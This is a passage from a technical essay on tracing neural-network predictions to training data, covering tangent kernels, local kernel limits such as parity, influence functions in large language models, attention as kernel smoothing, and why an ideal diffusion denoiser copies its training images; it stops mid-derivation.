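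More kernel movement during training doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned better features. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and with shuffled ones. The distance between the initial and final kernels was similar in both cases, although only training on the correct labels helped the network classify new images. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also distinguishes a kernel that has moved from one that has acquired information about the task. Even movement that doesn't improve the features complicates tracing, because a network that memorises shuffled labels may have weights that depend on those labels as much as a good classifier's weights depend on the correct ones.

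All these experiments track the kernel as a whole. Measuring the reweighting term for one example would require changing its label, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the weights from the two runs.

### When the kernel stays fixed

How much the tangent kernel changes during training depends on how far the parameters must move to fit the data. Suppose a network's output starts at zero and an engineer multiplies it by a large number $\alpha$. The original output then needs to change by only $1/\alpha$ as much, so the parameters move less. The gradients change roughly in proportion to that movement, so the relative change in the kernel also shrinks like $1/\alpha$. Theorists call training lazy when the kernel stays almost constant and rich when it changes substantially.

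Göring and colleagues used this scaling on a fully connected network learning "staircase" functions, in which simple terms help a learner find more complex ones. Without the scaling, once there were about 3,000 examples, the kernel changed more for correct labels than for shuffled ones. Multiplying the output by 100 removed that difference but left the test error largely unchanged.

Width has a similar effect under one scaling but not under another. The kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, which divides each neuron's contribution by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the width. Dividing by $N$ instead forces each neuron to change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so the kernel changes even in the limit. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes these two limits, the tangent-kernel and mean-field regimes, as the most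 extensively studied. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists the initial size of the parameters, the scale of the output layer and the learning rate among the factors that decide between lazy and rich training. Because none of these is a property of the data, a developer can make the weights more or less dependent on labels without changing the training examples.

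Whether a wide network stays near its linear approximation also depends on the loss. The gradient of squared error vanishes once the network fits its targets, but cross-entropy can always be lowered further by making correct answers more confident. A wide network trained with cross-entropy may therefore stay near its linear approximation at first but eventually leave it. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows this with a fully connected network of width 2,000 trained on six points on a circle. The network's outputs and tangent kernel both diverged as training continued.

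A penalty that pulls the parameters back towards their starting values prevents this. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that, with such a penalty and a convex loss, a wide enough network stays close to its linear approximation at all times. The gap is at most a constant times $(\log N)^c/\sqrt N$, with high probability over the random initialisation.

### Can a fixed kernel learn features?

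The LessWrong post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* calls tangent-kernel theory a good first step but argues that it can't account for feature learning. In the infinite-width limit, no single neuron's function changes during training. A neuron that detects cars would therefore have to exist at random initialisation, which is extremely unlikely. The post concludes that such models also can't do transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related task from fewer examples.

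One commenter objected that useful features may be combinations of many neurons, and that the right combination could change substantially even if each neuron changes by a negligible amount. The post's writer agreed that some combinations change substantially, including the one that produces the output, but argued that almost all others don't. The commenter also pointed out that training on an old task changes where training on the new task starts, which can affect the solution. In response, the writer withdrew the claim that transfer is impossible and said that a fixed kernel does the least transfer possible.

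The formula for a wide network trained to convergence supports the weaker claim. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the new task's targets plus a remainder from the starting function, which here is the function learned on the old task. The weights depend only on the kernel, so they are the same with or without the old task, and all the transfer is in the remainder. As the writer noted, flipping the sign of every target in the new task can turn transfer from helpful to harmful, because the weighted sum changes sign but the remainder doesn't. A network that had learned to detect eyes could use that feature whether or not the signs were flipped.

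Another commenter suggested that car detectors might already exist at initialisation, citing the lottery-ticket results, in which researchers find good subnetworks inside large random networks by deleting connections. The writer replied that such detectors would be too rare among the neurons to affect the kernel much, and that choosing which connections to delete is a form of training. This reply seems right, since a fixed kernel cannot give a rare useful neuron more influence than the rest.

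The experimental evidence in the thread was modest. The writer cited a study that compared trained networks with the solutions given by their initial tangent kernels. The kernel solutions were less accurate by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. The gap was smaller for wider networks but did not disappear.

Later work shows that fixed kernels can do more than the post might suggest, but they often need a lot of data. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) used kernel regression to predict the output at an eighth input from a sequence of seven input-output pairs. Each sequence was generated by a hidden linear rule, and the training data contained only 16 different rules. With enough sequences, the kernel came close to inferring rules that were not in the training data. Their theory predicts that with still more sequences,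 it will memorise the 16 training rules and get worse on new ones. An ability that looks like adapting to a task therefore doesn't require feature learning, though Turnbull and Simon say that feature learning makes it more efficient.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) estimates the difference for nonlinear rules that depend on one direction in a $d$-dimensional input. A feature learner, which can find the direction, needs many more than $d^2$ training sequences, while a kernel learner, whose features are fixed, needs many more than $d^{2p}$, where $p$ is the degree of the features. For $d=100$ and $p=2$, $d^2$ is 10,000 and $d^{2p}$ is 100 million. The kernel learner also needs about $d^k$ examples within a sequence to recover a component of degree $k$, while the feature learner needs only about $d$. However, longer sequences always help the kernel learner and can hurt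 the feature learner.

### Fine-tuning with a kernel learned earlier

A fixed kernel is more plausible when training starts from a network that already has useful features. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with few examples. On 12 of them, a predictor using the pretrained model's tangent kernel reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Only eight tasks also showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning, under a lenient criterion that required the linear approximation to achieve at least half of fine-tuning's improvement.

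Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the same model with an added pull towards its pretrained parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and measured how far the model's outputs were from those of its linear approximation. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, a pull of strength 10 reduced the gap from 2.79 to 2.30 and accuracy from 91.6% to 91.2%. A strength of 50 reduced the gap to 1.71 but lowered accuracy by more than two points. Weak pulls made the gap larger than it was with no pull, up to 3.40. These results suggest that a strong pull makes fine-tuning more linear, but the model was still some distance from a fixed-kernel predictor.

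Even if the kernel stayed fixed during fine-tuning, its similarities would come from pretraining, so the pretraining data would affect every weight without appearing in the sum.

### Training a network without its labels

If the labels affect the weights only through training, keeping the labels out of training removes the reweighting term. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, did this by extending the method that Jeffares and colleagues use to write a network as a weighted sum of targets. They trained each network on random targets and recorded the weights as they accumulated. They then fixed the weights before multiplying them by the real targets. The result is a linear smoother whose label sensitivities are exactly its weights.

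Researchers usually decide when to stop training by checking predictions against held-out labels, but this would make training depend on the labels again. Allerbo and Schön instead stopped when the predictions at new inputs would vary about as much as the targets. They drew these inputs from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training inputs. A label-free version of cross-validation failed because it always selected no training at all.

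Their networks had one hidden layer of 200 neurons. Each run used 500 training and 100 test examples, and they repeated the run ten times on different subsets of the data. They used random targets in the same way for random forests, which average many decision trees. The table shows median accuracy for the two image data sets and median $R^2$, the share of variance explained, for the others.

| Data set | Network, with labels | Network, without | Forest, with labels | Forest, without |
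|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Steel production energy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| CPU run time | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Superconductors | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| City power consumption | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The networks trained without labels did about as well as those trained with them, except on MNIST, where they scored seven points lower. The comparison slightly favours label-free training, because the ordinary networks had 20% of their training examples held out to decide when to stop. Still, the result suggests that a network can form useful similarities without seeing its labels.

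Allerbo and Schön's result probably reflects their small training sets more than deep learning in general. Göring and colleagues found that a large image classifier and its fixed tangent kernel had similar test errors on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 training examples. On staircase functions, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's after about 1,000. Allerbo and Schön used only 500 examples, so one would expect little benefit from label-dependent features. Their accuracy of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 is also far below what deep networks achieve with the full data set. They attribute the low accuracy to the small training sets.

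Training the networks on all-zero targets gave virtually the same results as training them on random targets. A network with zero targets only has to cancel its own initial output, so its kernel probably changes little. The label-free networks may therefore have been close to predictors with a random fixed kernel, and the ordinary networks may not have needed much more than that.

In a random forest, the labels do shape the similarities, because each tree uses them to choose which inputs to split on, much as the nearest-neighbour rule chose its coordinate. With random targets, the forest's $R^2$ on CPU run time fell from 0.96, the best result of any method on that data set, to 0.34. Allerbo and Schön suggest that the best possible model may always be a weighted sum of targets whose weights don't depend on the targets. The forest result doesn't refute this, since some other label-free method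 might do as well, but the difficulty of finding a hidden direction with fixed features makes their suggestion unlikely to hold for large inputs and limited data.

Similar accuracy also doesn't show that an ordinarily trained network has label-free weights, because two models can be right equally often while relying on different examples. Allerbo and Schön offer a replacement network that is easier to trace, but they don't recommend it for practical use. It requires the tangent kernel at every training step and all the queries in advance, and a single CIFAR-10 experiment with 500 training examples took 45 minutes on one processor. The replacement network's weights still depend on the other training inputs, so calculating the effect of deleting an example would generally require training again.

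## Distant examples and predictions outside the range of the data

Predictions made with a fixed kernel are easier to trace to training examples than those made with a learned one. But if the fixed kernel is also local, it may need training examples near every rise and fall of the target function. Networks can sometimes learn such a function from far fewer examples, and then examples quite unlike the query must be helping to determine the prediction.

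### An example for every variation

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) made this argument in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* about a large class of methods that includes the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. If every target contains the same amount of random noise, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain mean of $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ targets, which they call the effective number of examples. This number must be large for a reliable prediction, which worsens the problem of distant neighbours in high dimensions. If inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube in $d$ dimensions, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides of length $0.01^{1/d}$, which is 0.01 in one dimension, 0.63 in ten and 0.95 in a hundred. With the best bandwidth, it takes on the order of 400,000 examples in ten dimensions to match the accuracy of 100 examples in one.

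Bengio and colleagues note that $d$ here is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, which may be much smaller than the number of pixels in an image. But a function with many variations can require many training examples even in two dimensions. Suppose a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of Gaussians of equal width, each centred on a training example, plus a constant. If a straight line crosses the boundary between the classes $m$ times, the sum must include at least $m/2$ Gaussians. The same bound applies to the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with a Gaussian kernel, since dividing by the total similarity doesn't change the sign.

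Their example is a wavy boundary that a line crosses 19 times. Reproducing it takes at least ten Gaussians, whatever their coefficients, although a formula for the wave would need only a few numbers. They concede that this bound applies only to reproducing the boundary exactly. If most of the data lie well away from the wave, a straight boundary might do nearly as well, and two Gaussians can produce one.

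### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is +1 if it contains an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so all of a string's nearest neighbours have the opposite label.

Suppose the training set contains every string of $d$ bits except the query. With a Gaussian kernel, each bit in which a string differs from the query multiplies its similarity by the same factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. For the query 000 and $\gamma=0.5$, the other seven strings are:

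| Bits that differ | Number of strings | Label | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.125 |

The Nadaraya-Watson prediction is $(-1.5+0.75-0.125)/2.375=-0.37$, while the correct answer is +1. The same calculation for any length and bandwidth gives

$$f(x)=-\,\text{parity}(x)\,\frac{1-(1-\gamma)^d}{(1+\gamma)^d-1}.$$

The fraction is always positive, so the estimator gets the sign wrong for every string, even with all the other strings to learn from.

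Choosing better coefficients doesn't remove the need for examples. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* proves that a sum of equal-width Gaussians centred on bit strings, plus a constant, needs at least $2^{d-1}$ Gaussians to classify every $d$-bit string correctly by parity. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel is a sum of this kind, so its training set must contain at least half of all possible strings, which is more than 500 million for 30 bits.

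If the centres can be anywhere, $d+1$ Gaussians are enough. One way is to put the centres at points whose coordinates are all equal, because the distance from such a point to a string depends only on how many ones the string contains. A 30-bit string can contain from 0 to 30 ones, so 31 Gaussians with different centres can give each of the 31 counts its own value.

### Features that connect distant inputs

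Parity is easy to predict from the number of ones in a string. The strings 1111100000 and 0000011111 differ in every bit but have the same number of ones, so they have the same parity. One training example for each possible count is then enough to label every string. Even the Nadaraya-Watson estimator would succeed if it compared strings by their counts with a narrow bandwidth, so it failed because of its measure of similarity rather than the averaging.

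Finding the feature is the hard part, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it can be done without detailed knowledge of the task. A learner that preferred functions with short descriptions, such as short C programs, would find parity from few examples, because the program for parity is short however many bits the input has.

Networks usually combine many features, so an example can affect a prediction without matching the query on any of them. Suppose the true function adds up the effects of two yes-or-no features. An example with neither feature has target 1, one with only the first has target 3, and one with only the second has target 4. An additive model fitted to these examples predicts $3+4-1=6$ for a query with both features. The first example matches the query on neither feature, yet its weight is −1, equal in size to the other two weights. With 20 such features, 21 well-chosen examples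 determine the predictions for all 1,048,576 combinations. Most of those combinations don't resemble any training example, and correcting a single label could change the predictions for at least half of all combinations.

### Beyond the highest target

The prediction of 6 is also higher than any of the three targets. A weighted average always stays within the range of its targets, whatever the kernel, so learning a better measure of similarity wouldn't help. This limit is harmless when the output is a probability, because targets of 0 and 1 span the whole range. It matters for quantities such as prices and temperatures, which may rise above every value in the training data.

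Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and each target equals its input. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, the Nadaraya-Watson prediction is 9.92 at input 12 and 10.00 at input 20, since nearly all the weight is on the example at 10. Bengio and colleagues show that far from the data, a predictor with a local kernel either becomes constant or gives the target of the nearest training example. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel becomes constant, and its prediction returns to zero.

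A ReLU network, by contrast, can predict values outside the range of its training targets. Its function consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so along any straight line leading away from the data, its output eventually continues at a constant slope. A network with tanh activations levels off instead. The ReLU network may continue a linear trend correctly, but if it has learned a sine wave on an interval, it will not continue the wave. The ability to leave the range of the targets is therefore necessary for some kinds of extrapolation but far from sufficient.

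### Near in gradient space

In response to the argument about local kernels, Domingos says that the path kernel compares gradients instead of inputs. Two inputs can be far apart but have similar gradients, as in his example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close in gradient space.

This is exactly true for the model $f(x)=a\sin(bx+c)$. Its gradient with respect to $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$\bigl(\sin(bx+c),\;ax\cos(bx+c),\;a\cos(bx+c)\bigr),$$

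which equals $(1,0,0)$ at every peak when $a$ and $b$ are positive. A small training step on one peak therefore moves all the others equally. But whoever wrote down this model had already put the sine wave into it, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn that the function repeats.

Even if a network learns this, the list of relevant examples gets longer. With 100 waves in the data and ten training examples close to each peak, a query at a peak has 1,000 near neighbours, and the kernel does not favour the ten that lie next to it. Pooling the peaks lets the model work with fewer examples per wave, but it also spreads each prediction over more examples in total.

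Charpiat, Girard and colleagues measured such neighbourhoods in trained networks in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. One network had five hidden layers and learned a sine wave from 2,048 points around a circle. For each input, they added up the cosine similarities between its gradient and those of all the inputs. With two waves around the circle, the total was roughly 1,000. This total could come from about 1,000 near-identical inputs or 2,000 moderately similar ones, but in either case the neighbourhood contains far more than a handful of inputs.

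When Charpiat and colleagues put more waves around the circle, the total fell in inverse proportion to the number of waves. This suggests that the network did not treat all peaks alike. If it had, the total should have stayed about the same, because the share of inputs near some peak doesn't depend on the number of waves. The evidence is indirect, since they were not testing Domingos's claim and used the gradients at the end of training rather than throughout it.

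They also studied networks that align maps of buildings with satellite images, using 3,045 image patches. People could usually see the resemblance between a patch and those measured as most similar to it, such as other suburbs for a suburb or other car parks for a car park. Some matches were hard to interpret. For one suburban patch, the similarities added up to 1,277, 2,486 and 395 in networks from three successive rounds of training, so the size of its neighbourhood of similar patches depended heavily on the round.

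Charpiat and colleagues also derive an exact link to the Nadaraya-Watson average. When training on squared error has converged, the gradient of the loss is zero. Taking its dot product with the query's gradient gives

$$\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)=0.$$

Dividing by the total similarity shows that the kernel-weighted average of the labels equals the kernel-weighted average of the network's own predictions on the same examples. So the network's output equals a Nadaraya-Watson average only after smoothing. At a single input the two can differ, and in the satellite task they differed by 4.4 pixels on average.

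The weights in this average had $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx0.02$, equivalent to averaging about 2,500 examples equally. Averaging over so many examples largely cancels random errors in the labels, which helps to explain why the median error was only 3.5 pixels after three rounds, even though the training maps were misaligned by a median of 18 pixels. Redefining "near" does pick out a real and useful neighbourhood here, with a few recognisable patches among the examples with the largest weights, but the weight is spread over too many examples for anyone to read through them all.

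### From discs to filled shapes

Courtois and colleagues examined what the tangent kernel can explain on tasks of increasing difficulty. The first two tasks used 1,024 points in the plane and a three-layer network with ten neurons in each hidden layer. In one, the network had to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points within 0.5 of its centre. It classified every point correctly and put the boundary at a radius of about 0.75. For a given query, the 100 training points most similar by the kernel were close to the 100 nearest by ordinary distance.

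In the other task, a straight line separated the classes, and the network reached 99.8% accuracy. It had stretched the space so that most of a query's neighbours shared its label. In both tasks the kernel gives a list a reader can understand, though for the circle ordinary distance would have worked almost as well.

Courtois and colleagues also found that a linear classifier separated the classes in the circle task perfectly using only the gradients. This adds little, because the gradients include the values in the last hidden layer, and the network computes its answer as a linear function of those values.

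The kernel was much less informative in the third task. Each input was a row of 64 pixels with two of them marked, and the task was to determine whether pixel 32 lay between the marks or on one of them. After training on 1,024 of the 2,016 possible rows, the network classified all of them correctly. By the kernel's measure, the rows most similar to a query were those that shared exactly one mark with it. Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to tell from these similarities how the network separated the classes.

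For a query with marks at 20 and 40, the correct answer is yes. Of the 124 rows that share exactly one of these marks, 63 have the answer yes and 61 no. These rows are also the closest to the query by ordinary distance, so a list of the most similar examples would be nearly evenly split. The answer must therefore depend on finer differences among the terms of the sum.

Filling in a shape from its outline is a parity problem, because a pixel is inside the shape if the number of outline marks to its left in the same row is odd. Courtois and colleagues designed a convolutional network that can compute this exactly for rows of 128 pixels, and tested whether training on 10,000 examples would find the solution. With fewer than eight channels, training found the solution only if it started very close to it. With eight or more, training did find it, and a network trained on rows with 10 marks had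 an error of about $10^{-7}$ on rows with 20.

Small changes to the network's design prevented this result. Widening one of the filters stopped training from converging. With extra layers, the network learned only an approximate solution. After training on rows with 10 marks, its error was about $10^{-4}$ on rows with 4 marks, $10^{-3}$ with 10 and $10^{-2}$ with 20.

They also trained a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, to fill in two-dimensional outlines, using 10,000 examples. Its output overlapped the correct shape by 99.8%, measured as intersection divided by union. It did well on some tricky outlines unlike those in its training set, but the overlap fell to 51% on an even more intricate shape.

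The failures don't establish Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples, though Courtois and colleagues interpret them as support for it. The U-Net's kernel took too much computation to obtain, so they could not check whether the U-Net failed for lack of similar examples. Domingos's theorem also covers both the network that extrapolated from 10 marks to 20 and the networks that failed, so it can't explain the difference between them. The architecture and the training procedure evidently mattered a great deal.

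### How concentrated influence is in language models

For large language models, researchers estimate how much the log-probability of a response would change if the training set contained one more copy of a given passage. These influence scores approximate the effect of deleting a passage, not its contribution to a sum, and they contain errors. They still give some idea of whether a response depends on a few passages or on many.

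The first measurements on large models found that influence was partly concentrated. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues looked at models with up to 52 billion parameters. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of training passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the response. In a scan of five million passages, that top 1% is still 50,000 passages. Grosse and colleagues call the measure crude because it ignores negative scores, which may cancel some of the positive ones.

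Single passages had little effect on the largest model. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage to the training data would make the whole response 2.7 times as likely. None of the eight responses that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage with a score that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They conclude that the model learned these responses from many passages together. Near-copies of a passage in the data could also keep its score low.

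The scores also tended to be lower in the larger model. For four responses, they show one highly influential passage from the smallest model and one from the largest:

| Response | Score, 810 million parameters | Score, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects trading some harmlessness for helpfulness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| Names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | 0.055 |
| Jokes that Justin Bieber runs Canada | 2.570 | 0.096 |
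| Solves a word problem about selling hair clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |

These are selected examples. For the word problem, the smaller model's passage comes from a legal dispute about a lift accident and has little in common with the problem except the word "clips", while the larger model's passage works out the average number of friends in a group of girls. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same research, describes how the researchers took the ten English passages that most influenced a response about being shut down and measured their influence on the same exchange in Korean and Turkish. This influence was considerably stronger in larger models, although the English passages had hardly any words in common with the translated exchanges.

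Language models appear to use their training data differently when they recall a fact than when they work out an answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues scored the influence of five million documents on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers, and their influence varied less from question to question. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared in those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

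The influential documents for mathematics often showed the method instead. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating slopes. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. In the smaller model, the documents' influence scores for pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for questions that looked similar but needed no calculation. Some of the correlation came from the formatting of the answers, and Ruis and colleagues think superficial similarities could explain most of it for linear equations.

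In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, even though the total was smaller, so influence is not simply more spread out for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues warn that the greater share may be noise, because the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence had nothing to do with that question.

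A list of influential documents for one model may also be useless for another. The 7- and 35-billion-parameter models had trained on the same data, but across 36 shared questions their influence scores had an average correlation of only 0.02. The highest correlation was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered identically. However, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters and found that changing the mix of training data generally affected their losses in similar ways. The effect of a whole category of data seems to carry over between models much better than the estimated effect of a single document, though errors in the estimates probably account for part of the difference.

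Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, then tested whether influence scores pointed to those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

High influence scores for sentences without the target construction may be partly errors and partly a result of how models learn. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and the model still learned to accept them from related constructions. In another experiment, with invented words, models learned from direct evidence but failed to generalise from indirect evidence.

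*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that stylistic influence also typically comes from several training samples rather than one passage.

Looking only at the most influential training example can reverse the conclusion. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence in an answer came from training data about the subject or from text that merely expresses confidence. For OLMo2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, text expressing confidence appeared more influential when the researchers considered only the top example for each question. But when they averaged the scores of the top ten examples of each kind, those about the subject had more influence.

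## Attention and diffusion models

The exact Nadaraya-Watson formula also appears in two places in current AI systems. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, compute it in an operation called attention. The formula also gives the best possible answer to the task on which developers train diffusion models, which generate images. However, attention averages over the user's prompt instead of the training set, and a diffusion model that learned the best answer would only copy its training images.

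### Attention as kernel smoothing

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. To update one token's vector, an attention head computes a query $q$ from that token, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from every token it can draw on. Its output is

$$\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},$$

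where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. This is a Nadaraya-Watson average in which the keys are the inputs, the values are the targets and the exponential is the kernel. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the match in the notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), last updated in April 2026. Shalizi argues that neural network researchers reinvented kernel smoothing around 2015, and credits Tsai and colleagues with the first published statement of the connection, in 2019.

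Each attention weight is proportional to a Gaussian similarity between the query and the key, times a factor that grows with the length of the key. This follows from $q\cdot k=\tfrac12(\|q\|^2+\|k\|^2-\|q-k\|^2)$, because the factor containing $\|q\|^2$ cancels when the head divides by the total. If all keys have the same length, the kernel is exactly Gaussian with $h^2=\sqrt d$. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that attention can also compute a Gaussian-kernel average of arbitrary vectors if a suitable nonlinear function transforms them first.

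The network learns this measure of similarity during training, whereas a statistician's kernel is fixed. It multiplies token vectors by two learned matrices to get queries and keys, so a verb's query can match the key of its subject several words earlier. Because the matrices differ, one token may be similar to another without the reverse being true. Training can also change the bandwidth by scaling the matrices. In an example from *Queries, Keys, and Values*, three tokens with scores of 0, −1 and −2 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by ten gives the first token 99.995% of the weight.

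This average contains no training examples. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, one attention layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, computes about 1.6 million numbers as keys and values, all from the prompt. The training data affects the result only through the model's learned parameters. A weight of 0.9 on the word "Paris" therefore shows where one head gets its output, but not which training documents led the model to connect that word with the question.

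Attention weights are a limited guide even to the prompt. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions, so a weight on a position isn't simply a weight on the word there. A transformer also runs many heads in parallel, combines their outputs linearly and passes the result through further nonlinear layers, so a head's output may not affect the answer. Testing whether it does requires changing that output and seeing what happens to the answer.

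A model that keeps its training examples can take the same kind of average over them. In *Supervised learning pays attention*, Craig and Tibshirani (2025) score two rows of a table as similar if many trees of a random forest put them in the same leaf. For each new case, they use these scores to weight the training rows and fit a separate lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, then blend its prediction with that of an ordinary lasso. The blend had lower error than the ordinary lasso on 11 of 12 data sets. Each weight belongs to a specific training row, but it depends on the labels because the forest was trained to predict them.

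### In-context learning as kernel regression

During in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The prompt might contain several input-output pairs followed by a new input. These pairs serve as the training set, so the model's whole answer, not just one head's output, might be a Nadaraya-Watson average.

*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training a single attention unit on many regression tasks amounts to learning the bandwidth. If every task has a constant function with noisy targets, the best bandwidth is infinite, which gives every target equal weight. Attention without the exponential can't adapt in this way, because scaling its matrix leaves the relative weights unchanged.

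*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a full transformer can compute the Nadaraya-Watson estimator exactly. The proof doesn't show that training leads to this, but plots for prompts of 8, 16 and 32 examples show a strong correlation between attention scores and a Gaussian kernel. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes work on large language models by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed predictions from attention weights with high accuracy. In their theory, the answers approach kernel regression as the number of examples in the prompt grows, which would explain why examples similar to the question help most.

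Other experiments found different methods. According to the review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained on linear tasks can learn ridge regression, and later studies found behaviour like gradient descent or Bayesian inference. The method a model uses affects how much credit each example in the prompt gets. Suppose a prompt contains A, B and C from the earlier worked example and asks for the output at the same query. Removing A would raise the answer of a model that computes a Nadaraya-Watson average, but lower the answer of one that computes kernel ridge regression.

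To measure how a pair in the prompt affects the answer, one can remove it and run the model again. This requires neither retraining nor knowing the method the model uses, but it traces the answer only to the prompt. Attention's weighted sum doesn't include the training sequences from which the model learned to use such pairs.

### The best denoiser for a finite training set

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. To train one, developers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of a training image and train a network to recover the original. The loss is the squared error, and the same network handles all noise levels.

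Suppose there are $n$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, all equally likely to be the original. The probability that noise turns $x_i$ into the noisy image $x$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x_i$ was the original is this quantity divided by its sum over all training images. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible originals:

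$$D(x,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is a Nadaraya-Watson average with a Gaussian kernel, and the noise level is its bandwidth. Each training image is both an input and a target, so editing an image changes both its weight and its target. The deletion formula still holds, and each weight is the probability that the noisy image was made from that training image.

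For example, let the training set contain two one-pixel images, −1 and +1. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a noisy input of 0.2, the similarities are $e^{-2.88}$ and $e^{-1.28}$, so the weights are 0.17 and 0.83. The output is 0.66, which is neither training image. When the original is uncertain, the best single guess is a blurry average of the possible originals.

### Why the best denoiser only copies

The compromise disappears as the generator removes the noise. In a common version of the procedure, lowering the noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ moves the image towards the denoiser's output, leaving a fraction $\sigma'/\sigma$ of the gap. In the example, halving the noise to 0.25 moves the image from 0.2 to 0.43. At this noise level, −1 has a weight of about one in a million, so the denoiser's output is almost exactly +1. Removing the remaining noise gives +1.

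The same happens with any finite training set. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes it as positive feedback. An image slightly closer to one training example gives that example more weight, which pulls the image closer still. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the generated image ends up at the nearest training image.

With real images, one example gets nearly all the weight very early in denoising. Suppose two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels differ by 0.5 in each of their 3,072 values, and a developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to one of them. The noise is ten times larger than the difference, yet the original typically gets about five million times the weight of the other image, because each value provides a little evidence and the evidence adds up over all 3,072.

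A diffusion model that produces new images therefore cannot have reached the minimum of its training loss. In practice, more data would not stop the ideal denoiser from copying, since the training set would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Averaging patches instead of images

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each output pixel depends only on a limited region around it, and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They derived the best denoiser that has both properties. For a pixel at position $\ell$, it is

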